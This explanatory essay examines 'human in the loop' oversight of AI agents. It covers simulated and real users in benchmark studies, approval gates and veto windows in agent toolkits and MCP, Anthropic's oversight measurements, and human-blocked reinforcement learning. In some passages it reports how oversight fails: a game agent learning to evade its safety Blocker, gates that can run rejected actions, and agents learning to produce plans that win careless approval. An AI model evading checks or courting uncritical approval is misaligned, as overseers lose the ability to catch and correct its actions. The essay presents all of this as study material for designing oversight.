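
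The abbreviation HIL is ambiguous too. Control engineers use it for hardware, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI agents that a person can steer. Readers can usually tell from context which meaning is intended, since "firmware" and "time steps" suggest hardware, while "participants" and "workload" suggest people. But a product sheet that says only "HITL tested" lacks this context, and the drone it describes may have passed its tests without a pilot ever using it.

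### Why people are hard to repeat

A hardware test is fairly easy to repeat. Engineers can simulate the same gust at the same moment and expect nearly the same response, and Bélanger and colleagues list this consistency among the advantages of a virtual plant. Tests with people are harder to repeat because people's responses vary. A human controller who has already seen a near miss in a scenario will look for it the second time, and one who slept badly may overlook it.

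Researchers can't remove this variation, but they can keep it from favouring one design. If every controller tries the old procedures in the morning and the new ones in the afternoon, they will be more practised but also more tired when they try the new ones. Having half of the controllers start with the new procedures balances these effects. Recruiting more people also helps, though experts are expensive and many studies have only about a dozen participants.

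Small trials are good at finding common problems but often miss rare ones. If a screen confuses one person in five, there is a 93% chance that it will confuse at least one of 12 participants. If it confuses one person in 100, the chance is only 11%.

They are much worse at showing that a problem is rare. Suppose 20 people each try a system once, as the shop's employees did with the refund agent, and nothing goes wrong. If the sessions are independent and the system's failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. Statisticians call 14% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With one failure in 20 sessions, the bound rises to about 22%. To lower it to 1%, the researchers would need 299 sessions without a failure.

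Even these figures hold only if the sessions are independent and resemble real use. Twenty sessions with four people provide less evidence than 20 sessions with 20 people, because each person tends to repeat the same habits. If all the participants are honest employees, the bound doesn't apply to customers who are trying to cheat.

### Real and simulated users

Running hundreds of sessions with people is slow and expensive, so developers of AI agents often have a second language model play the user. A widely used example is τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks. The simulated customer receives written instructions, for example to return an air purifier, and chats with the agent, which looks up orders and changes a database. Software then compares the database with the expected result and marks the task as passed or failed.

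A simulation that only models a person isn't a human-in-the-loop simulation, because no person takes part. The Defense Department's glossary uses the term "human behavior representation" for a computer model that mimics what people do. Confusingly, it uses "human centered" both for simulations that include a person and for those that only model one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models imitate human users. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three separate groups each covering every task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent, which was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

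This may be because simulated customers are easier for the agent to deal with, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". About 29% of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" or "sorry" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In the air purifier task, the person typed just a name and postcode, had trouble with identification and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, the agent found the order at once, and the conversation took three turns. Simulated customers also tended to give more details up front and to complain less when the agent made a mistake.

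A simulated customer that is harder for the agent to serve isn't necessarily more realistic. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

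Better instructions didn't fix the problem in a small experiment with 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on an index from 0 to 100 that measures overall similarity to people. The best of the 31 models scored 76.0. The groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7, which gives an idea of how much human participants vary.

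Participants often disagreed with the automatic marking behind all of these success rates. They judged 71% of the conversations marked as failures to have been successful, and 33% of those marked as passes to have been unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is still informative, because the same software marked both sets of conversations, but neither number reliably measures how many customers got what they wanted.

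### Which people take part

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked a similar question with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. Each participant played the customer in four of these tasks, in random order, with GPT-4o again as the agent.

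In this study, simulation underestimated the success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some others. Tasks that had never succeeded in simulation succeeded 31% of the time with participants in the United States, while tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded 39% of the time with those participants. Some of the first difference is probably luck, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Luck explains the second difference less well, because the average for all retail tasks was about 68%, so tasks picked for scoring 60% should, if anything, have scored slightly higher on another try.

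The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. The same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks was 67% when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore report a nine-point improvement after changing only the simulated customer.

Results with real participants also depend on who takes part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though one of the two groups had only 22 members. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The simulated customers were also a poorer guide to results for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20 points across the difficulty levels, compared with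 12 for speakers of Standard American English. A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers, or only with its own office staff, could easily miss such a difference.

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers mostly made the agent look better than it did with people, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the agent's performance. The two studies used different agents and different selections of tasks, and both agents are now old, so the exact percentages are of limited use for today's products. Both groups concluded that results with simulated users can't simply replace results with people. The human participants were playing a role, with none of their own money at stake, so even their results may differ from those with real customers.

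Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people. If the agents rank in the same order both times, the cheaper simulated results become more believable.

### What a passed test assures

A simulation test gives evidence about one version of a system under the conditions the testers chose. A flight controller that has handled 500 simulated gusts will probably handle the 501st. If the simulation contained no ice, the test gives no direct evidence about how the controller handles ice. If the maker later updates the flight software, somebody has to decide whether the old results still apply.

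Taking part in a test also gives a person no authority over the system once it is in use. Directing simulated air taxis for NASA doesn't allow controllers to ground real ones, and the people who played customers for Zhou and colleagues can't stop an airline's agent from cancelling the wrong booking. A safety driver can intervene during a road test, but that test uses a real car on a real street rather than a simulation. Test results can keep a product off the market, which may prevent more harm than any later supervision, but only if a manager or regulator with the power to delay the launch reads the results and acts on them.

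## People who approve or stop an agent's actions

Labels and tests shape the refund agent before it is deployed. After that, a person can affect a particular payment only through the operating loop. Either the payment waits for the person's approval, or it goes ahead unless the person stops it.

### What happens by default

Baum and Laux use "in the loop" only for a person who must approve an output before it takes effect, and "on the loop" only for a person who can stop an output that would otherwise take effect. The output can be a prediction, a recommendation or an action such as a payment.

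Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the computer has, so moving from approval at level 5 to a time-limited veto at level 6 is one step like any other. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the kind of role the person has, not just its size.

Suppose the shop's only approver goes home ill at noon, and all 60 of the day's large refunds arrive that afternoon, averaging $350 each. At level 5, the agent pays none of the $21,000, and 60 customers wait. At level 6, with a 30-minute veto window, the agent pays the full amount. Acting can be the safer default, though. If the agent's job were to shut a valve when it detected a gas leak, there would be good reason to let it act when the approver is missing.

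If an employee reads a claim during the veto window and lets it pass, the payment would have happened without them. Baum and Laux don't consider the watching pointless, because the employee would have stopped a bad claim. If the employee vetoes a payment, that outcome depended on them, just as it would at a gate. A list of the refunds that employees stopped therefore can't show whether a shop uses a gate or a veto window, because the two differ in what happens to refunds that nobody looks at.

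### Before, during and after the payment

Baum and Laux distinguish three ways of being on the loop. In the *synchronous* mode, a person monitors the system as it runs and can stop an output before it takes effect. In the *asynchronous* mode, the person reviews what the system has done, perhaps in a daily log, and can change only what it does later. In the *anticipatory* mode, the person sets limits before the system acts. At the shop, an employee with a veto would be synchronous, a manager who reads last week's payments on Monday would be asynchronous, and a manager who sets a maximum refund would be anticipatory.

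*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of asynchronous oversight. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, so it went into the assistant only once during the three-month study. If the assistant explained a formula wrongly, a tutor's feedback could help prevent later wrong explanations, but the student would already have read the first one.

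The anticipatory mode is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary design, since every design decision limits what a system can do later. For a choice to count as this mode rather than design, Baum and Laux require that the person set the limits for a particular use of the system, while it is in service, and be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. They expect this mode to matter more for agents, which may act too fast, or in too many places, for anyone to check each decision.

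This is probably right, but it makes the category broad, because anyone who can revise a limit counts as on the loop. A manager who set the refund limit in March and hasn't looked at a payment since would qualify, as would one who checks the results every Friday. Baum and Laux add that neither would count as providing human oversight unless they were properly prepared for it.

### Where the process starts and ends

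One person can have several of these roles at once, so whether a system has a human in the loop can depend on which function is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too quickly for anyone to stop it, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has anticipatory control over it.

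The same is true within a single refund. Suppose the shop's gate covers the payment tool but not the tool that writes to customers. The employee is then in the loop only for the payment, and the agent could tell a customer that $350 is on its way before the employee has seen the claim.

Refusals can escape review in a similar way. When the agent turns down a valid $350 claim, it doesn't call the payment tool, so a gate on that tool isn't triggered. To catch wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, the shop has to hold every large request for a person to review, whatever the agent has decided.

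### How an approval gate works

Software toolkits for building agents now include approval gates as a standard feature. A widely used one comes from the company LangChain. If the refund agent decides to pay $350 for a broken vase, the gate works like this:

1. The model writes a tool call with the name of the payment tool, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet.
2. The toolkit intercepts the call and checks it against the developer's rules. A rule can hold every call to a tool, or only some of them, such as payments above $200.
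3. The toolkit pauses the run and saves its state, so that it can continue later from the same point.
4. The shop's software shows the employee the proposed payment.
5. The employee approves the call, edits it or rejects it, and the software passes the answer back.
6. The toolkit resumes the run. It executes an approved or edited call. After a rejection, it skips the call and gives the model the employee's reason.

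An edit might reduce the payment to $300. LangChain advises keeping edits modest, because a large change can lead the model to change its approach and perhaps use the tool again. The toolkit also offers a fourth answer, "respond", for when the person does the tool's job, such as by answering a question from the agent. The model treats this response as a successful result, so LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. If an employee "responded" to a payment request with "the photo is fake", that would stop the payment, but the agent might still tell the customer that the refund had gone through.

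OpenAI's toolkit pauses and resumes a run in much the same way. An approval normally covers one call, but according to OpenAI's guide to the toolkit, the developer can extend it to all later calls to the same tool in that run. If the shop chose this option, an employee who approved a $20 payment would also be approving any later payment in the run, including one of $2,000.

### How a gate can fail

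An agent can go ahead with an action that a person has rejected, even when the approval button works. LangChain's toolkit checks a conditional review rule again when the run resumes, and the rule has to give the same result as before. If the call no longer needs review under the rule, the toolkit ignores the employee's decision and runs the tool. Suppose the rule uses the shop's current limit, and a manager raises that limit from $200 to $500 while a $350 claim is waiting. The agent will then pay the claim even if the employee clicks "reject".

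A coding mistake can also cause double payments. When a LangChain run resumes, it restarts the step in which it paused, so any code before the pause runs again. If a developer put the payment before the request for approval, the agent would pay once without consent and again when the run resumed. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause, or to write them so that repeating them changes nothing.

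Delay causes problems too. A customer whose claim waits over a weekend may phone the shop and get the money from somebody else. A payment that was correct on Friday may then be wrong on Monday, even if an employee has approved it. LangChain therefore recommends checking outside information again after a long pause, before doing anything that changes it.

One response is to move approvals out of individual applications and into a separate service that all of a company's agents share, as proposed in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026). The company specifies when an agent has to ask, who should answer, what kind of answer the agent needs and which channel to use, such as email or a messaging app. A change to the refund limit would then apply to every agent at once, and the company could examine all its approvals in one place.

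Cheng and Cheng also suggest using these records to decide which approvals to drop, since repeated approval of similar actions may mean that the agent can safely do them alone. It may also mean that nobody is reading the requests. An employee who clicks "approve" 60 times a day without looking leaves the same record as a careful employee whose agent makes no mistakes. A company relying on these records could therefore stop requiring approval for actions that nobody had ever checked.

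### When nobody answers

In LangChain's toolkit, an unanswered request pauses the run indefinitely, and the tool doesn't execute. OpenAI's toolkit also keeps the run paused, and the basic approval procedure OpenAI describes has no deadline. In both toolkits, the agent normally doesn't act if nobody responds, which corresponds to level 5.

Other software lets developers limit how long an agent waits for approval. Cloudflare's agent documentation describes one kind of approval that can wait for months or years and another that expires at a time the developer chooses. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows how to build an agent that analyses a request, such as deleting test data from a live database, and then pauses for approval. The time limits keep running even if something interrupts the program.

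The developer still has to decide what the software does if an employee doesn't respond within the time limit. If it rejects a refund after 24 hours of silence, no refund is paid without the employee's approval, so the employee is still in the loop. If it pays the refund, the employee has only a 24-hour veto and is on the loop. Both versions may have the same two buttons, and the product page may call both "approval". A buyer can find out which version a product uses by asking for a demonstration in which nobody clicks anything.

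### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. In the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. Applications should also show which tools the model can use, indicate clearly when it uses one and ask the user to confirm operations. The protocol's working draft has the same wording.

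In technical standards, the capitalized word MUST marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from if they have good reason and understand the consequences. The protocol's overview says that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives such words their special meaning only in capitals. The overview also states that the protocol can't enforce its security principles. The message that calls a tool contains the tool's name and inputs, which don't show whether anybody approved the call.

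The recommendation is also unclear about what the person does. "Able to deny" could describe a gate, where each call waits for consent, or an override, where calls go ahead unless the user objects. The advice to ask for confirmation suggests a gate, but one passage recommends confirmation for operations in general, while the security advice on the same page recommends it only for sensitive ones. The protocol doesn't require any particular way of involving the user, so an application that runs every tool call without asking can still use MCP.

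A person can supply input that a tool needs without approving its action. Under MCP, a tool can return a request for more information, such as a GitHub username. If the call can't finish without the username, the person who types it in is in the operating loop in Baum and Laux's sense, but supplying it doesn't require them to judge whether the action is a good idea.

### How much the refund gate covers

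The shop's gate holds 60 of the 1,000 daily requests, or 6%. Large refunds matter more than their number suggests, though. If the small refunds average $40 and the large ones $350, and the shop pays them all, the amounts are:

- without approval: 940 × $40 = $37,600
- with approval: 60 × $350 = $21,000
- total: $58,600

The gate therefore covers about 36% of the money but a much smaller share of the agent's actions. If each request takes four tool calls, for example to find the order, check the delivery, pay the customer and write a message, the agent makes 4,000 calls a day, and an employee approves 60 of them, or 1.5%. All three percentages are correct, but a vendor would probably prefer to quote 36% and a critic 1.5%.

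A threshold is a sensible way to use limited staff time. If each review takes five minutes, 60 reviews take five hours, which one employee can manage. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten employees, and the shop would have little reason to use an agent.

But customers can learn where a threshold is. Suppose customers split each of 20 large refund claims into two of $175. The gate then holds only 40 refunds, worth $14,000, and its share of the money falls to 24%, though the limit and the total paid out haven't changed. A rule that checks one payment at a time can't detect this, so the shop would need one that adds up each customer's refunds over, say, a month.

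Coverage also doesn't measure how well the employee reviews. If three of the 60 large claims are false, a careful employee might save the shop $1,050 a day and a careless one might save nothing, but the gate covers 36% of the money in both cases.

### Anthropic's 73%

The best-known measurement for agents in general comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, the service that lets other companies build products on its Claude models. They found that 73% of the calls "appear to have a human in the loop in some way", 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions.

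Claude read each call with its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and estimated whether a person was involved. The researchers didn't ask the companies how they supervised their agents. In a selection the researchers checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one where there was none. For example, an agent might be analysing a message written by a person who wasn't directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

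The bound is somewhat uncertain. Anthropic can't see the rest of its customers' systems, so an agent that seems to act alone may have a person checking its work later. The report's figures are also inconsistent. A footnote gives 80% as the upper bound for calls with "direct human oversight", but the main text gives 80% as the share with any safeguard and 73% as the figure for humans.

The bigger difficulty is that "in some way" could cover several kinds of involvement. A programmer who approves each command before it runs has a gate. One who gives an instruction, watches the agent work and can interrupt it has an override. One who only answers the agent's question about a file name has supplied information. The 73% could include all three, and it doesn't show how large each group is, so it doesn't mean that people approved 73% of the actions.

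It also doesn't show whether people were involved where it mattered most. About 8,000 of the sampled calls appeared irreversible, and about 270,000 appeared to have no human involved. Based on the published totals, a person could have been involved in all of the irreversible calls or none of them. Human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

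The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. A programming agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as an agent that sends one payment. The figure describes Anthropic's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026 reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether a given company's refund agent has a person involved.

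### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic measured approvals and interruptions separately in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. With a similar increase in experience, users went from interrupting about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. In Baum and Laux's terms, many users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

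Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, and argues that people can oversee it effectively without approving every action. It advises policymakers not to require such approval. Anthropic sells the agent and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable, because a user who stops a bad plan after two minutes may do more good than one who approves 40 separate commands.

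The interruptions are limited evidence of safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Users were clearly paying some attention, but these figures don't measure how often they prevented harm or how many harmful actions they missed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

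An override is also useful only while somebody is there to use it. Most turns in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A programmer who watches the whole time can stop a mistake as it happens, while one who goes to lunch will probably find out about it afterwards. In Baum and Laux's terms, the programmer who leaves has moved from synchronous to asynchronous control without changing a setting.

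The agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The agent decides when to create this temporary gate, so the gate helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty but not when it is confidently wrong. Only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches.

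### Why a required click may not be oversight

Suppose the shop's employee sees only an order number, an amount and two buttons, can't open the customer's file, and must clear the queue by noon. The employee is a gate, because no large refund goes out without a click. But the employee can't tell a false claim from a true one, so a false claim gets through as easily as it would without the gate.

Baum and Laux reserve "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and can intervene, and who can thereby substantially reduce the risks it creates. They treat this as a role on the loop, separate from supplying a required click, though one person can do both. By this definition, a supervisor with the full file, the authority to refuse and an hour to do so may protect the shop better than a compulsory approver with none of these. They apply the same reasoning to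 the human oversight requirements in European law.

A compulsory approval step catches false claims only if the approver has the information and judgement to spot them. The distinction between approval and oversight can still seem artificial, because an approver who opens every file and rejects the false claims is doing what most people would call overseeing the agent. The step helps by making sure that no claim goes out unread for lack of staff. Even with a careless approver, it stops payments when the employee is away and leaves a record of who approved what.

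The employee should also get information from a source other than the agent. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a system from people whose judgement depends on how the system presents the world. MCP's security advice is to show users a tool's inputs before the call, so the employee would see that the agent is about to pay $350 for a vase, but not whether the vase was broken. If the only evidence is the agent's sentence "the photo confirms the damage", the employee can check whether the payment matches the agent's conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is true.

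Even well-informed reviewers may struggle with reviewing. The tutors Faas and colleagues studied disliked how repetitive it was. A filter for choosing conversations made it more stimulating, but changes to the interface didn't resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their feedback had any effect.

The shop can test its approval step by adding ten invented false claims to the queue each month, with payments disabled, and counting how many the employee rejects. If the employee rejects nine, the approval step probably catches most similar false claims from customers. If the employee approves all ten, the shop still has a human in the operating loop for every large refund, but no reason to expect that person to stop a false claim.

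## When one person is in two loops at once

So far, the employee who approves the refund agent's large payments has been only in the operating loop. Suppose the shop now saves every approval and rejection and uses them to train the next version of the agent. Each decision then releases or stops one payment today, and may also influence how the agent judges other customers next month. Many real systems join the loops like this, which is one reason people confuse the meanings of "human in the loop". A person can still be good at reviewing payments but bad at providing training data, or the reverse.

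### Blocking an agent while it learns

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so an agent normally has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it. That is unacceptable if the mistake is hitting a pedestrian. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, looked for a way to train an agent without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that its human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. Their method puts a person between the agent and the world:

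1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The person lets it through or, if it would be catastrophic, substitutes a safe one.
3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.
4. The software saves the situation, the proposed action and the person's decision.
5. The researchers use the saved decisions to train a second model, the *Blocker*, which imitates the person and takes over permanently.

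Until step 5, the person is in both loops. Each block prevents an action and supplies training data for both the agent and the Blocker. After step 5, the person can no longer stop any actions, but their earlier decisions still shape what the Blocker does.

Saunders and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games. Nothing real was at stake, so they declared certain events catastrophic: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers watched the agent, which took about four and a half hours with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

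Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

The researchers also tried penalties without blocking, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even an agent that had mastered Pong still needed blocking, because it kept attempting the forbidden move about once every 100 games. The attempts became much rarer when the researchers switched off learning, so they concluded that the agent was forgetting how bad the move was once it had stopped making it.

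A player who dies at the right moment in Road Runner repeats part of the first level, where the agent could score more points than on the second. Dying could therefore raise the agent's score. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to get past an early version of the Blocker by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume the Blocker failed because this position looked too different from its training examples. They checked the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A person still watching the game would probably have recognised the danger in the corner without retraining.

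### How long a person would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour by multiplying three numbers: the time a person needs for each observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from. For Pong, this gives:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The middle number was low because a new agent attempts the forbidden move often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the move, it attempted it about once every 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate at least a year. An approval gate has a similar problem. As an agent improves, its reviewer sees fewer mistakes,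 so each example of a mistake takes more staff time to collect.

Later researchers have tried to reduce this labour. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) uses a model of the environment to help generate the Blocker's training data. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a robot's software to predict when a person would take over, and treats a likely takeover as a sign of risk. *UniIntervene++* (2026) leaves the timing of most interventions to a learned agent but keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

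### Robots that learn from takeovers

When a person takes control of a robot, their actions now often become training data. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator watched robot arms practise tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. When a robot got stuck or seemed about to go wrong, the operator took over with a 3D mouse, corrected the movement and handed control back. The software stored these corrections in two collections, one of human demonstrations and one of the robot's recent experience. The robot's own actions went only into the second. Each round of training drew equally on both collections, so the corrections had extra weight.

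Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, although fitting a timing belt took six. The robots then succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, and in all ten attempts to assemble a whole IKEA shelf. Robots trained only to imitate people succeeded about half the time on average. The share of time that people controlled the robots fell to zero during training.

To test whether the takeovers mattered, Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 demonstrations, instead of the usual 20 to 30, and no corrections. It inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. But it flipped an object in a pan every time, so takeovers helped with some skills and were unnecessary for others.

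The operator's two roles can conflict. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches to finish the task, because the software then overestimates how well things are going, which can make training unstable. In their experience, robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. In a factory, an operator who stepped in early and finished every job might produce more that day, but the robot would probably learn more slowly.

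A takeover also doesn't automatically become training data. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that keeps learning while it works. The system records whether the person or the robot's own software produced each action. At the end of an attempt, the operator confirms whether the task succeeded. The system discards failed attempts, so any takeovers in them control the robot at the time but aren't used for training. It also leaves out every 50-action stretch that mixes human and robot control.

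The system kept about 22 minutes of movement from attempts at inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, and a person controlled the robot for only 48 seconds of that time. After training, the robot tried the task 20 times without help. Each attempt had two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, and the robot reached 32 of the 40. When the researchers used only the human-controlled stretches from the session, it reached 27. The robot's own successful actions therefore seem to have been useful too, though a difference of five milestones on one task could be partly luck. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only successful attempts may bias what the robot learns.

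Researchers disagree about how much to trust human takeovers as training examples. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) labels every human correction as a good action. The paper calls this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions", but also says that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, assumes that takeovers vary in quality, which seems more realistic. An operator who yanks the arm away from a colleague's hand has used the override well but has given a poor demonstration of how to insert a memory card.

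### Safety drivers

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car during a road test and takes control when the car seems about to make a mistake. Saunders and colleagues compare this with a licensed driver supervising a learner, and note that safety drivers intervene often, especially early in a car's development.

The road and the pedestrians are real even during a test, so the driver is on the operating loop and has an override that works immediately.

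A takeover is also a test result. Suppose a company's drivers take over 12 times in 1,000 miles. That number depends on the drivers as well as the car, because a nervous driver takes over more often and an inattentive one less often. If the company wants to publish a low number, its drivers have a reason to wait a little longer before stepping in, which makes the test more dangerous.

After a takeover, nobody knows for certain whether the car would have braked in time. Engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator, where the software keeps driving without the driver's intervention. They can also add the recording to the training data. Both may improve later versions of the car, but the pedestrian's safety during the original drive depends on the driver braking in time.

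### Planting errors to test approvers

Some tests, like the invented false claims in the shop's approval queue, examine the person instead of the machine. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If an approver misses a canary, the employer can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that staff may try to improve their scores instead of reviewing carefully.

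*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

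One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision. They approved 94% of the necessary actions, but also 40% of those that went beyond the tasks (96 of 238).

The 40% may overstate how often people made mistakes. Yan counted an action as a mistake if the tasks didn't call for it, but some participants may have wanted it anyway. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Without that action, the share falls to 32%. Only seven people let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

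Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the tasks, they approved 67% of them. Seeing fewer requests than the first group didn't make them stricter. Yan notes that the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Participants in all the groups said they felt highly in control.

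Errors are harder to catch when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent whose programs sometimes contained planted defects. Some defects made the visible checks fail, while others broke a less obvious requirement that those checks didn't catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident even as they missed silent defects. They ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

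A better display may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people reading a step-by-step record of an agent's work missed small errors with important effects. Their new interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

Experts miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem in the system's.

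These studies measure how people use the power to check or approve, which a test of the agent alone can't do. They don't show that every approval gate lets through 40% of bad actions. The participants in Yan's study had no money at stake, and a clerk who handles refunds every day would know the work better but might also be more bored. A shop would have to test its own staff to find its rate.

### How careless approvals could teach the wrong lesson

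Mitchell and colleagues trace the duties of an AI agent's user to aviation, the weapons debate and machine learning. Their account is a brief interpretation of the history, not a study of how people used the phrase, but it fits the separate meanings that Anderson and Fort found. They also identify a real difficulty, which is that the user is usually trying to get something done and so has a reason to approve the agent's next step quickly.

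They then describe how these duties could interact badly. A tired user approves plans without reading them properly. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains on them. The agent learns to produce whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the next user less reason to look closely, so approvals become even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer rewards approval and approval no longer reflects careful review.

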